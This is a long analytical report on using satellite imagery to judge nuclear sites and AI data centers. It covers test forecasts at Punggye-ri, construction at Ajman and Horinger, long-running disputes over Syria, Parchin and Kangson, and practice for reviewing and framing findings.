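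But steam doesn't show how much power the reactor produces or what Pakistan uses it for. Mansoor Ahmed, a lecturer in Islamabad who studies Pakistan's nuclear program, accepted that the reactor was running but called the estimate of its power "speculative at best." He also pointed out that any of the reactors at Khushab could be used partly or wholly to make tritium, a form of hydrogen that increases the power of a nuclear weapon. Operators make tritium by putting lithium in the reactor. The steam would look the same from orbit whether the reactor was making plutonium or tritium.

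An analyst can see steam only while the reactor is running, but some traces last longer. North Korea has a stand for testing rocket engines at Sohae, a satellite launch site on its west coast. 38 North's *Sohae Satellite Launching Station* (2025) reported that an image from October 4, 2025, showed burn marks in the channel that catches the stand's exhaust. The marks were small, so the analysts thought North Korea had tested a small engine for a rocket's upper stage. An orange residue suggested what kind of propellant the engine used. No satellite had to be overhead during the test, although the marks don't show exactly when it happened.

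### Forecasts at Punggye-ri

North Korea's nuclear test site, Punggye-ri, is the best place to check forecasts of what a site's owner will do next. NTI's *Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Facility* lists six tests there: one each in 2006, 2009 and 2013, two in 2016, and one in September 2017. Seismometers detect the explosions, so there is little argument about when a test happened. IRIS (2017), a US seismology consortium, gives the time of the 2006 test to the nearest second.

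Analysts watch Punggye-ri's tunnel entrances, called portals, and the piles of rock outside. On December 30, 2015, Liu noted a newly cleared path on the rock pile at the North Portal and said its purpose was unclear (*High Resolution Satellite Imagery Shows Continued Tunnel Construction at Punggye-ri*). North Korea tested a bomb a week later. The table lists this and other dated assessments, with the time from each to the next test. It is a selection, since 38 North alone has published dozens of reports on the site.

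| Date | Who | Assessment | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 25, 2013 | 38 North | could test within "a few weeks or less" of an order | 18 days later |
| April 24, 2014 | 38 North | activity "probably related to preparations for a detonation" | 20 months later |
| December 2, 2015 | 38 North | no indications of an imminent test | 5 weeks later |
| December 30, 2015 | Liu | purpose of new activity unclear | 7 days later |
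| April 2016 | 38 North | little evidence of an imminent test, but possible | almost 5 months later |
| September 8, 2016 | 38 North | unclear whether activity is test preparation | the next day |
| March 30, 2017 | CNS | another test "might be imminent" | 5 months later |
| April 12, 2017 | 38 North | "primed and ready" | almost 5 months later |
| August 30, 2017 | 38 North | no visible sign of an imminent test, but possible at any time | 4 days later |
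| June 2022 | Beyond Parallel | preparations finished, timing up to Kim Jong Un | none by September 2026 |

The assessments just before the last three tests gave little or no warning, and the most alarming assessments came months too early. In April 2017, 38 North saw a small vehicle or trailer at the North Portal, about 11 covered pallets and a group of people in formation. South Korean military officials reported nothing unusual at the time, according to The Japan Times (2017). In an image from late August, the site looked quiet, with no vehicles or people visible at its command center and the plastic roof of a greenhouse rolled back. North Korea carried out its sixth test a week later.

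38 North's report from January 2013 looks the most accurate. A pile of material near the command bunker had shrunk over the previous month, and 38 North suggested that crews might be using it to seal the tunnel. It estimated that North Korea could conduct a nuclear test within a few weeks of an order, and the test came within a few weeks of the report. Because 38 North did not predict when Kim Jong Un would give the order, it would have been equally correct if he had waited another year.

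### Why the signs were hard to read

North Korea's preparations for the 2013 test gave analysts a pattern to look for. According to 38 North, activity seemed to peak two or three days before the explosion, and then all the equipment, vehicles and people left. 38 North's *Update on North Korea's Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site* (2014) adds that sealing the tunnel entrance is one key sign of an imminent test.

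If the pattern holds, the most useful signs are visible for only a few days. The images behind the reports of September 2016 and August 2017 were 13 and 7 days old, respectively, when the tests took place. A quiet site is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that nobody is planning a test or that the workers have finished preparing and left. The quiet in August 2017 was therefore weak evidence that no test was coming, and 38 North sensibly refused to rule one out.

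North Korea also hides its work. In August 2016 it put up a canopy at the North Portal that 38 North thought was clearly meant to conceal equipment or activity. 38 North's *North Korea's Nuclear Test Site* (2016) concluded from the January test that North Korea could test at short notice while hiding its preparations from satellites. In June 2022, Beyond Parallel wrote that visible construction at another tunnel might be meant either to expand the site or to deceive.

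### The test that everyone expected in 2022

Governments with better images and secret sources have also struggled to predict tests. In April 2014, South Korea's defense ministry warned of a test during President Obama's visit to Seoul. 38 North thought a test was unlikely, and none took place during the visit. In the run-up to a North Korean party congress in May 2016, South Korea strongly suggested that a test would come soon, but it didn't come until September.

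The longest run of failed forecasts began in 2022, when North Korea reopened a tunnel that it had closed in 2018. On April 21, The Washington Times (2022) reported that US national security analysts expected a test by the end of the year, and possibly within a week. Klingner (2022), in *Waiting for the North-Korean-Nuclear-Test Godot*, lists several moments when people expected it:

- two North Korean anniversaries in April
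- President Biden's trip to Asia in May
- the US-South Korean military exercises in August

In October, South Korea's intelligence service said that a test was likely by the US midterm elections on November 8. Beyond Parallel published an image from the day before the elections and described all preparations as complete. The next predicted date was November 29, the fifth anniversary of North Korea's declaration that its nuclear force was complete, but Yang (2022) reported that this prediction had failed as well.

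Some forecasters were more skeptical. In *Will North Korea conduct a nuclear test* (2022), the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked 172 people whether there would be a test by March 31, 2023, and their final combined forecast was 6 percent. They could keep updating until the question closed, when hardly any time was left for a test, so the low final figure is weaker evidence of foresight than an early forecast would have been.

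In the fall of 2024, South Korea's national security director saw "a high possibility" of a North Korean nuclear test around the US presidential election, according to Beyond Parallel's *Update on Punggye-ri Amid Increased Tension*. No test happened then either, and as of September 2026 the 2017 explosion was still the last test at Punggye-ri, according to Metcalfe's *North Korea's nuclear tests*.

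### Ready is not the same as about to

The people who called the tunnel ready in 2022 may well have been right. The chance of a test in a given month is the chance that the site is ready, multiplied by the chance that Kim orders a test if it is. Images can push the estimate of readiness close to 100 percent. After that, better images add almost nothing to the forecast, because it depends on whether Kim orders a test.

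The chance that North Korea's leadership will order a test in a given month has usually been small. The country carried out six tests in the 132 months from October 2006 through September 2017, or about one every 22 months. Someone who predicted "no test" every month would have been right about 95 percent of the time. If the tunnel was ready from June 2022 and the chance of an order was 5 percent a month, the chance of reaching September 2026 without a test was about 7 percent. So the monthly chance was probably lower than 5 percent, unless the tunnel or the bomb had a problem that no image showed.

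Sydney Seiler, a North Korea specialist at the US National Intelligence Council, offered one explanation in January 2023, saying that the country had no urgent need to meet an "artificial deadline" (Kwon, *US Intelligence Agencies*). A finished tunnel lets Kim choose when to test, and he can keep that option for years. Anniversaries and elections may affect his choice, but there are so many that a commentator can nearly always find one coming up.

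Forecasters can also avoid being wrong by saying that a test is possible at any time. This statement helps a government decide whether to keep its sensors ready, but nobody can score it as a forecast, because it is correct whether or not a test happens.

### Sohae and the Hanoi summit

In 2018 North Korea partly dismantled the launch site at Sohae during its talks with the United States. In early March 2019, 38 North and Beyond Parallel reported that crews were rebuilding structures at the launch pad and the engine test stand. The key image was from March 2, two days after Kim Jong Un and President Trump ended their summit in Hanoi without a deal. Beyond Parallel suggested that North Korea might be showing its resolve after the United States refused to lift sanctions.

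The timing didn't clearly support the idea that North Korea was reacting to the summit's failure. The summit was on February 27 and 28, and 38 North could say only that the work had started between February 16 and March 2, so it may have begun before the summit. Crews had also done a lot by March 2, which would have been hard in two days. If the work started before the summit, North Korea might have been preparing for the talks to fail, or restoring something that it could give up again in a deal.

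Some people also feared a launch. North Korea launched no satellite from Sohae in 2019, although in December it announced two tests there, probably of rocket engines. The analysts had been right about the construction. Daily images from the last week of February could have shown when the construction started, but not why North Korea was doing it.

### A data center's steel frame

Companies often announce construction milestones for AI data centers, so analysts can compare the announcements with dated images. The Federation of American Scientists did this for a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the company Khazna planned 20 data halls of 5 megawatts each.

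Khazna accurately said on October 15, 2024, that it had broken ground. A free European satellite image from the day before showed the outline of the site and disturbed soil. On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations and large areas of bare ground.

The 18-day gap leaves a little doubt, but later images remove most of it. In an image from August 22, what looked like the steel frame was only nearing completion, and the eastern part of the building still had exposed foundations. The federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures." If so, the phrase was a poor guide to the building's progress.

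The images also made the first opening date implausible. Khazna had said that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, less than a year after the groundbreaking. That date looked optimistic from the start, since the federation says that data centers usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening. In late August, with a month of the quarter left, the building still had no finished roof. Khazna had already announced in April that the "initial project phase" would open in December 2026, a much more realistic date about 26 months after the groundbreaking.

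An unfinished roof is good evidence that a data center won't open next month, but a finished one is much weaker evidence that it will, because much of the remaining work happens indoors. The last step in the federation's construction sequence is commissioning, when the operator tests the equipment and brings it into service.

### Blurred fans at Horinger

Epoch AI judges whether a finished data center is running by looking at the fans on its cooling equipment. Many satellites record different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan can leave colored smears in the image. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* classifies the first building at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, China, as operational in June 2025 because it was structurally complete and some of its fans were smeared.

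They also look for water vapor. On March 5, 2026, they saw it above some of the first building's cooling towers but not at Building 4, which still had a crane over it. They concluded that Building 4 was not yet running at full capacity. Vapor is easier to see in cold weather, so its absence on a summer day would be weaker evidence. In this case, the first building was a useful comparison because it was on the same campus.

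By May 12, Building 4 had smeared fans and parked cars, and the analysts classified it as operational too. The fans are much better evidence than the cars. The Federation of American Scientists warns that vehicles show only that staff are probably on site, and the cars could belong to construction workers. The fans are imperfect evidence too, because wind can turn an idle one.

Smeared fans also don't show how much of a building is in use. When Epoch AI classified Building 5 as operational in August, it raised its estimate for the site from 87 to 170 megawatts of IT power, although only some of the fans were smeared. The estimate allows for empty racks by using a reported occupancy rate of about 76 percent for the wider area, but that rate could be wrong for any one building.

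### Has anyone scored the opening dates?

Epoch AI also projects when buildings will open. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of its past projections with when the buildings actually opened. An outsider would need dated copies of the old projections to make that comparison, because Epoch AI revises its pages as new evidence comes in.

Epoch AI projects that Building 2 at Horinger will be operational on December 22, 2026, which will soon allow a small test of its forecasting. A local government announced that the building had passed a completion step around September 23, and the analysts added three months for installing the servers. They project that Building 6 will be operational on February 17, 2028. To get that date, they averaged two estimates of how long the work would take, about two years based on earlier buildings at Horinger and 550 days based on a similar building at another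 Huawei site. Those estimates are six months apart, so the date is only approximate.

Scoring the projections will also be imprecise, because an image shows only that a building was running by a certain date. Building 4 could have reached full operation at any time in the 68 days between March 5 and May 12. For Building 5, 98 days passed between the last image that showed it unfinished and the first that showed it running. A projection two months off could look correct. More frequent images would shorten these gaps, but Epoch AI had only seven high-resolution images of Horinger, going back to 2023.

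### The fans cool any kind of work

Signs that a data center is running don't reveal its workload. The fans remove heat from the chips whatever the chips are computing, just as the cooling towers at Khushab remove heat from the reactor whether it is making plutonium or tritium.

Measuring the heat more precisely would help only a little. The Federation of American Scientists notes that analysts can't tell from ordinary images how fast the fans are turning. Frequent thermal images might show whether the load stays steady or follows the working day, and a daily cycle could be a sign of customer traffic. But an operator could fill the quiet hours with training, and a steady load could also come from customers around the world.

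Forecasting what the owner will do is harder still. North Korea has to prepare a tunnel before a nuclear test, but a company can move chips from serving customers to training a model without sending a truck or a crane to the site. Seismometers can also show whether a predicted nuclear test took place, while analysts would have no similar way to check a prediction that a training run was about to start.

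## Settling disputes between analysts

Analysts can study the same images for years and still disagree about what a building is. Three such disputes, over sites in Syria, Iran and North Korea, each lasted more than six years, and the one over Syria lasted almost 19.

### The bombed building near Deir ez-Zor

On September 6, 2007, Israeli jets bombed a site in the Syrian province of Deir ez-Zor. Newspapers soon reported leaks that the target was a reactor of North Korean design. The Institute bought an August 10 satellite image of a long stretch of the Euphrates and searched it for the site. In *Suspect Reactor Construction Site in Eastern Syria*, Albright and Brannan (2007) picked out a square building about 47 meters on each side. It stood about 780 meters from the river, with what looked like a pump station on the bank.

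Their best argument was the Syrian building's resemblance to North Korea's small reactor at Yongbyon. The outer walls of the two buildings were about the same length, and a faint square on the Syrian roof was about the right size for a taller section like the North Korean building's. They estimated from the building's size that a reactor inside would have a power of 20 to 25 MWt, enough to make about one weapon's worth of plutonium a year. The Syrian building was too unfinished for a firm comparison, so they wrote only that it "may house a reactor under construction."

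The analysts relied heavily on the leaks, which gave them a region to search and a reactor to compare with. An older Google Earth image of the same building did not show the pump station, and Albright and Brannan admitted that without it the site's purpose would be very hard to interpret.

Jeffrey Lewis was skeptical of the leaks that month. In Arms Control Wonk's *More Syria Nonsense* (2007), he objected that a reactor with a water pump could not be a copy of North Korea's gas-cooled reactor. A reader pointed out the mistake, and Lewis added a correction. In such a reactor, gas carries the heat out of the core, and river water can then cool the gas.

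Later images were less useful because Syria had cleared away the building by October 24. The Institute for Science and International Security's *New Construction at Syrian Site* (2008) described a larger building on the same spot by January 9. The Institute could not tell what the new building was for and warned that it would make an inspector's work harder.

### What the governments knew

On April 24, 2008, the US government announced that Syria had been building a secret reactor with North Korean help, and released photographs from inside the building. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*, intelligence officials said they had been collecting information on nuclear cooperation between the two countries since 2001, but could not conclude that the building was a reactor until the spring of 2007.

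Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026) retells the journalist David Makovsky's account of what changed: in early March 2007, Israeli agents in Vienna copied photographs of the interior from a computer belonging to the head of Syria's atomic energy commission. The dates are consistent with this account. If it is right, a government with the world's best spy satellites still needed photographs taken on the ground.

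IAEA inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and took samples. They found particles of processed natural uranium, graphite and stainless steel. Syria said that the building had been a military facility related to missiles and that the uranium came from the Israeli weapons. The inspectors thought the weapons were an unlikely source because of the particles' shape and distribution. Syria then refused them further access to the site.

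In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. Its report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), drew on images that two governments had taken just after the bombing, when the inside was exposed. The images showed a large central hall, a cylindrical radiation shield and what looked like a pool for used fuel.

The plumbing was also strong evidence. The pumps could move enough water to cool 25 MWt, and a pipe led from the building back to the river, downstream of the intake. A missile building wouldn't need such a system. Syria said the pumps supplied a civilian water treatment plant about five kilometers away, but it connected them to the plant only after the bombing, when it also removed parts of the return pipe.

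### Kelley's case against the evidence

Robert Kelley, a nuclear engineer and former IAEA inspector, made the most detailed objections in *Water supply to the Syrian bombed site* (2015), a comment for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). He accepted that the building was "possibly a nascent nuclear reactor" but argued that the IAEA had misunderstood how it got its water.

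The river pump house was about 60 meters below the building, with no reservoir in between, so a power cut would have stopped the cooling at once. Water from the river would also have carried silt into the heat exchangers. The water treatment plant had settling ponds and stood about 50 meters above the building, so water could flow down to the building even without power. Images from 2004 already showed the trace of a pipeline between the plant and the building. Kelley concluded that the treatment plant was built for the site and that the river pump house was at best a secondary supply.

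This is good engineering, but it assumes that the builders of a secret reactor followed good practice. It probably also overstates the danger of a power cut, because a reactor of this type contains hundreds of tonnes of graphite, which would heat up slowly after a shutdown.

Both sides agreed that a buried line ran between the treatment plant and the building. The IAEA had labeled it a narrow pipe for treated water, an electrical connection or both, while Kelley thought it was the main supply. An image of a filled trench shows where a line runs but not how wide the pipe is, so settling the dispute required digging, and buying more images would not have helped.

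Kelley also listed expected signs of a reactor that were missing. The site had no security fence. The samples contained very little graphite, though a bombed reactor should have scattered tons of it. None of the concrete samples contained barite, which improves radiation shielding and which Syria had bought in large quantities. These absences are weaker evidence than they look, because Syria had spent seven weeks removing and burying debris before inspectors could get there. Kelley also wrote that the graphite was not reactor grade, but in a footnote he quoted the IAEA's finding that the particles were too small to test for purity.

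He was also probably wrong to write that US intelligence had "low confidence" that the building was a reactor. The Jerusalem Post's *White House statement*, which covered the 2008 briefing, suggests that the officials' doubts were about whether Syria wanted the reactor for weapons, since it had no known plant for extracting plutonium.

### Digging up the answer

After rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, Syria's new government let IAEA inspectors in. On July 17, 2026, it told the agency about an undeclared site. Inspectors visited that site in August and also watched crews excavate the bombed site. After a visit on August 29, the IAEA confirmed that the cooling infrastructure the crews had uncovered was "consistent with that of a nuclear reactor," according to ABC News' *Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour under Assad* (2026).

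That phrase adds little on its own, since the IAEA had reached much the same view of the pumps in 2011. The fuel is far better evidence. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*, reported that inspectors had verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them as fuel rods. The reactor at Yongbyon holds about 50 tonnes, so Syria had roughly one full load for a reactor of that size, and such rods have hardly any other use.

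The new evidence shows that the Institute identified the building correctly within seven weeks of the bombing. It answers only some of Kelley's objections:

| Objection | After the 2026 inspections |
|---|---|
| The river pump house was not the main water supply | Open: the IAEA has not said publicly which route the cooling water took |
| The site had no security fence | Answered: Syria built a reactor without one |
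| The samples contained very little graphite | Partly answered: Syria reportedly disclosed a stock of graphite meant for the reactor |
| The concrete samples contained no barite | Open |
| A nearly identical water plant at the Tibni salt mine might serve another hidden site | Open: nobody has publicly linked Tibni to the program |

The report of the graphite comes from *Turning a Page on Syria's Proliferation Past* (Stricker and Sharawi, 2026), an opinion article by two researchers at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. If the report is accurate, some of the graphite may never have been in the building. The missing fence may have been part of the disguise. Assad told the BBC after the bombing that the site had no air defenses, according to al-bab's *UN agency accuses former Syrian regime of covert nuclear activities* (2026).

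The IAEA's board closed the case on September 9 without objection. The agency still described the building as "very likely" a reactor (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*). Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said the former government's intentions "cannot be judged" (Murphy, 2026, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*). The Institute complained that the new evidence still didn't show the full extent of the project or of North Korea's help (Zappei and Colborne, 2026, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*).

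### An explosives chamber at Parchin

In November 2011 the IAEA reported that it had received information that Iran had installed a large steel chamber at the Parchin military complex in 2000. The chamber could contain the detonation of up to 70 kilograms of explosives, and Iran could have used it for tests related to nuclear weapons. Inspectors had visited Parchin twice in 2005 and found nothing unusual, but they had not gone to the building said to house the chamber. When they asked to see it in early 2012, Iran refused.

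That spring and summer the Institute published images of what it believed was a clean-up. They showed what looked like water running from the building, then two small buildings demolished, and then a cover over the main building. In 2013 crews laid asphalt over much of the area. The Institute's best argument was that the work followed soon after the request for access.

Kelley saw ordinary construction in the same pictures. In a comment for SIPRI in January 2013, he noted that crews had bulldozed about 25 hectares, including a field 500 meters north of the building, but had hardly touched the ground just west of it. Someone trying to get rid of uranium would have started next to the building. Kelley also doubted that anyone would use a closed chamber for such tests. His point about the soil was fair, but a chamber is meant to keep material in, so any traces might have been indoors, where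 no satellite could see the cleaning.

In September 2015 Iranian staff took samples from the building while the IAEA monitored them, and the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, went inside, where there was no chamber. The samples contained two particles of natural uranium that appeared to have been processed, which the IAEA considered too few to show that Iran had used nuclear material there. The agency also rejected Iran's explanation that the building had been a chemical store, and said that the work since 2012 had seriously undermined its ability to investigate. Both sides could claim some support from these findings, so the late access did little to settle the dispute.

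In January 2018 Israeli agents stole a large part of Iran's nuclear archive from a warehouse in Tehran. That October the Institute published an analysis of some of the documents, including photographs of a chamber inside the disputed building, which the Iranians had called Taleghan 1. Iran said the archive was a fake, and Israel chose which parts to release. But the IAEA followed up information about other sites described in the archive and in 2020 found uranium particles at two of them, which makes a complete forgery hard to believe.

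The photographs, which emerged almost seven years after the IAEA described the chamber, are strong evidence that it existed. They don't show that Iran used uranium in it, or that the bulldozers in 2012 were removing evidence.

A new dispute may be starting over Taleghan 2, a second test site at Parchin that the archive also described. The Institute saw a possible explosives vessel there in 2025. Israel bombed the site in October 2024 and March 2026. Crissy (2026), in *Satellite images show Iran rebuilding suspected nuclear weapons site*, reported that Iranian crews were repairing the damage by June. According to The Times of Israel's *Satellite images show Iran rapidly working to rebuild nuclear site*, the Institute saw trucks, cranes and concrete mixers in an image from September 13, but a tarp over the buried building hid the work underneath. The Institute said that it did not know what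 Iran planned to do there, and without inspectors, more images of the tarp are unlikely to reveal it.

### Workshop or enrichment plant at Kangson?

In July 2018 the magazine *The Diplomat* published the location of a suspected enrichment plant at Kangson, just outside Pyongyang. Jeffrey Lewis and colleagues at the James Martin Center had found it in satellite images, and US government sources told the magazine that American intelligence had long considered it an enrichment site. The images showed a large hall inside a walled compound. In winter the roof often had no snow when nearby roofs did, so the building was heated.

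Olli Heinonen, a former head of inspections at the IAEA, disagreed in a December 2020 article on 38 North. He thought the site looked more like a factory for centrifuge parts. It lacked some of the equipment he expected at a plant that handled uranium gas, and its security seemed too light. A heated workshop would melt the snow on its roof just as a centrifuge hall would, so the melted snow was consistent with either. But North Korea could have put the missing equipment indoors, and nobody outside the country knew how much security it thought was enough.

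By then analysts had years of images and could follow every new shed, but the two sides still disagreed. In early 2024 North Korea added an annex to the main hall at Kangson. That September its state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un walking among rows of centrifuges at an unnamed plant. Analysts could now compare the columns, the shape of the rooms and what looked like a new extension in the photographs with the Kangson building. In November Grossi said the photographs were consistent with the main hall and its annex, and by March 2025 he was calling Kangson an undeclared enrichment facility.

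North Korea settled most of the argument after a little over six years by releasing photographs of the plant. It has never confirmed the plant's location, however, and has kept inspectors out of the country since 2009. The photographs also show the plant only as it was in 2024, so Heinonen could have been wrong about Kangson's purpose all along, or North Korea could have installed the centrifuges after he wrote.

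### What ended the arguments

In all three cases the analysts had plenty of images, but the best new evidence came from other sources, and they had little control over when it arrived. It emerged because of a revolution in Syria, a burglary in Iran, and a dictator's desire for publicity in North Korea.

More images can settle a dispute when the disputed object is outdoors. Images of the cooling towers at Khushab settled the dispute over the size of Pakistan's second reactor. Images also settled a dispute in Memphis in 2025, after the mayor said that only 15 of the 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus 1 were running. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which was campaigning against the turbines, published thermal images taken from an aircraft that showed at least 33 were hot. The disputes at Deir ez-Zor, Parchin and Kangson, however, were about what was under a roof.

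Data center analysts have no inspectors or uranium particles to wait for, but they have some equivalents:

| Kind of evidence | Nuclear example | Equivalent for an AI data center | What it often leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official documents | Iran's archive | building and air permits, utility filings | whether the owner built everything it applied for |
| The owner's disclosure | North Korea's photographs | company statements, securities filings | whatever the owner prefers not to mention |
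| Pictures from nearby | the interior of the Syrian reactor | drone and ground photographs | which chips are inside, unless the camera is too |
| Testimony | the engineer who built the Hasaka factory | staff, contractors and suppliers | anything outside the witness's own job |

Some of these sources are more reliable than others. A securities filing is better evidence than a social media post, because a company can be punished for misleading investors. The SpaceX filing that gave the number of chips at Colossus 2 was more useful than Elon Musk's announcement of a gigawatt. Permits, such as the one for Google's cooling system in Omaha, are good for checking equipment, but a developer may ask for more than it builds.

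Testimony is the only item in the table that could easily reveal a data center's workload, and only a few people would know it. According to Al Majalla, a former director at a Syrian research center involved in the reactor said that staff sent there got no information outside their own fields. An electrician at a data center may similarly know its power supply to the megawatt but not whose model is running.

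### Where the evidence is scarce

Most of the good examples are American. In the United States, local governments publish permits, utilities answer to public commissions, and neighbors who object to the noise can fly a drone or sue. An analyst who misjudges an American site has a fair chance of discovering the mistake within a year or two.

China publishes some useful records. In July 2025 Bloomberg used investment approvals, tender documents and company filings to show that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in data centers in the country's western deserts. US export rules banned the sale of those chips to China, and Bloomberg could not establish how the companies would get them. The documents were good evidence that the companies wanted the chips, but not that they had obtained any.

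Export controls also give a Chinese owner a reason to hide which chips it uses, while an American company may publicize its chips. In 2023 China widened its counterespionage law to cover more kinds of documents and data, which makes it riskier for a contractor to talk to a foreign analyst. At Huawei's Horinger site, Epoch AI had a local government's notice but no count of working racks.

Companies in the Gulf publicize their projects heavily, but few public permits exist to compare with the announcements. At Ajman, the Federation of American Scientists could check the company's claims about construction because a steel frame is visible from orbit. A claim about chips would have been much harder to check. The United Arab Emirates banned recreational drone flights in 2022, after attacks on Abu Dhabi, and began easing the ban almost three years later. Most of the people who build and run data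 centers there are foreigners whose right to stay depends on a job, so they have a lot to lose by talking.

The US government probably has the best records on many Gulf sites. Since 2023, companies have needed US licenses to send the most advanced American AI chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, so US officials can see how many chips an owner has asked for and where the owner says they will go. The government does not publish the applications, so if outside analysts disagreed about one of these sites, an official might know who was right but be unable to say so.

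## Reviewing, wording and publishing a finding

Military and intelligence agencies train image analysts for several months and normally require a second person to check an analysis before it goes out. Outside government, the checks are looser. Puccioni and Ashdown's *Raising standards* attributes this to a shortage of trained reviewers and rivalry between organizations. Former government analysts could catch many mistakes, but secrecy agreements may stop them from correcting one in public. Newspaper editors are little help because few can question a satellite image as well as they can question a document.

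A careful group would take a finding through five steps:

1. A second analyst reads the images without knowing the first analyst's conclusion.
2. A specialist in the technology checks whether the equipment is what the analysts think it is.
3. The authors word the finding so that readers can tell what they saw from what they inferred.
4. They publish the location, the images and the dates, unless there is a good reason not to.
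5. They correct mistakes openly and leave the old claim where readers can find it.

A second analyst mainly catches misread shapes. Defense One's *Today, Everyone's a Nuclear Spy* recounts that amateurs mistook a livestock pen for an Indian nuclear test site and a hotel's round foundation for the start of a nuclear facility. Both claims became public before anyone corrected them.

A specialist can catch errors that a second image analyst would probably repeat. Cochran questioned whether the metal ring at Khushab had been identified correctly, but only after the estimate had appeared in newspapers. Similar errors are possible when counting chips in data centers. Nvidia's GB200 combines two B200 chips, and a GB200 NVL72 server contains 72 B200s. According to Epoch AI, people in the industry who mention "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 B200s. Someone who took them to mean 50,000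 GB200s would count 100,000 B200s, and someone who took them to mean 50,000 servers would count 3.6 million.

### A missile base and a "great deception"

On November 12, 2018, Joseph Bermudez, Victor Cha and Lisa Collins published a CSIS study of Sakkanmol, a North Korean missile base about 135 kilometers northwest of Seoul. They said they had located 13 of the country's roughly 20 undeclared missile bases, and that Sakkanmol housed short-range missiles.

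CSIS was careful about the details. The authors gave coordinates and about a dozen labeled images, and wrote "appears" or "unknown" where they weren't sure. They rejected 1999 press reports of underground launch pads at the base because no commercial image showed any. They had seen "only minor infrastructure changes" there since Kim Jong Un took power in 2011.

The *New York Times* broke the story the same day. In the article, which Pulse reprinted as *In North Korea, missile bases suggest a great deception*, David Sanger and William Broad wrote that the images suggested "a great deception" in which North Korea had offered to dismantle a major launch site while it kept improving more than a dozen other bases. They added that US intelligence had long known about the bases.

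The study's images could not support that charge, because all its dated images of Sakkanmol are from March 29, 2018, about eleven weeks before Kim and President Trump met in Singapore. CSIS did say the base was still active in November, but an active base is evidence of deception only if North Korea had promised to close it or denied having it.

The table sorts statements about Sakkanmol by the kind of evidence behind them, with similar statements about the Colossus 2 data center. The last Colossus 2 statement is hypothetical.

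| Basis | Sakkanmol | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible in an image | seven tunnel entrances, each 6 to 7 meters wide | 121 air-cooled chillers |
| Inferred from the image | the tunnels could hold a missile brigade's launchers | about 200 megawatts of cooling |
| Reported by other sources | the unit has 9 to 18 launchers | about 110,000 GB200 processors |
| Claim about intentions | North Korea is deceiving the United States | the owner is about to train a new model |

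### Nobody disputed the base

The South Korean president's office, the Blue House, responded the next day that the findings were "nothing new," according to CNN (2018). Its spokesman, Kim Eui-kyeom, said that "deception" was the wrong word because North Korea had never promised to dismantle its missile bases or joined a treaty that required it to (The Hill's *Trump*). Trump tweeted that the *Times* story was inaccurate and that the government fully knew about the sites, according to The Washington Times (2018). The *Times* stood by its story.

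The Blue House also confirmed that Sakkanmol was a base for short-range missiles. It was trying to play the story down, so it had little reason to invent a missile base. The confirmation didn't cover details such as the number of launchers. It also only partly tests image analysis, because Bermudez had been interviewing defectors and officials about North Korea's missile forces since 1985.

Most specialists rejected the charge of deception. Jeffrey Lewis told the *Washington Post* that Kim hadn't broken any promises (Taylor (2018), in *Newly revealed North Korean missile bases cast doubt on value of Trump’s*). The Heritage Foundation's *North Korean Missile Bases are a Violation, but Not a "Deception"* distinguishes breaking a rule from deceiving others about it. UN resolutions forbade North Korea's missile program, but North Korea had never agreed to give it up.

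The US government had helped blur this distinction. A State Department spokesman told the *Times* that Kim's commitments included eliminating his ballistic missile programs. But 38 North's *Reports of “Secret” North Korean Missile Bases* (2019) points out that the statement Kim and Trump signed in Singapore does not contain the word "missile".

### Who was to blame for the framing?

In *Who's Deceiving Whom?*, Joshua Pollack (2018), a researcher at the Middlebury Institute, blamed the newspaper. He called the study high-quality and found little in it to support the headline. He noted that US intelligence officials had publicly contradicted a 2017 story by the same two reporters about where North Korea got its rocket engines. He also worried about the effect on other analysts. Some people in Seoul suspected that somebody in Washington had arranged the study to disrupt a summit between the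 two Koreas. Pollack thought this suspicion was baseless.

Pollack advises researchers to offer an important finding to one careful reporter, who then has time to understand it. The *Times* reporters saw the CSIS study early and still wrote the story he objected to, so his advice depends heavily on choosing the right reporter.

The study's authors distanced themselves from the headline, and Bermudez told *Foreign Policy* that he "wouldn't phrase it that way." He did defend the word "undeclared," which the Blue House also disliked. He told Jung (2018), in *North Korea's Sakkanmol missile base still of great threat*, that the study used the word in a general sense and that people should read it without thinking of the negotiations.

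That defense is not very convincing. CSIS's *Undeclared North Korea*, an overview published with the study, said the bases would presumably be subject to "declaration, verification, and dismantlement" in any final deal. One of the study's key findings was that attention to North Korea's dismantling of the Sohae launch site obscured the threat from the undeclared bases. The *Times* based its charge on the same contrast. Cha also told the reporters that work at the bases was continuing, which was true but sounded more dramatic than "minor infrastructure changes."

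38 North's *The New York Times’ Misleading Story on North Korean Missiles* (2018) sided with Pollack and called the study careful. Two months later, after CSIS published a study of another base, Sino-ri, another 38 North article accused CSIS itself of creating a misleading narrative. It objected that the new study called the base "undeclared" even though Sino-ri had been in public sources since 2003.

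The *Times* deserves most of the blame because it made the claim about deception. But the authors could have prevented this by adding a key finding that the images did not show North Korea breaking any agreement with the United States. Readers of a study of an "undeclared" base, published during disarmament talks, were bound to wonder whether North Korea had broken one.

In a study of the Sinpung-dong base, CSIS (2025) still calls several other bases undeclared, but it adds that Sinpung-dong is not known to have come up in any past negotiations. This is a fairer way to use the word because readers learn what it does not imply.

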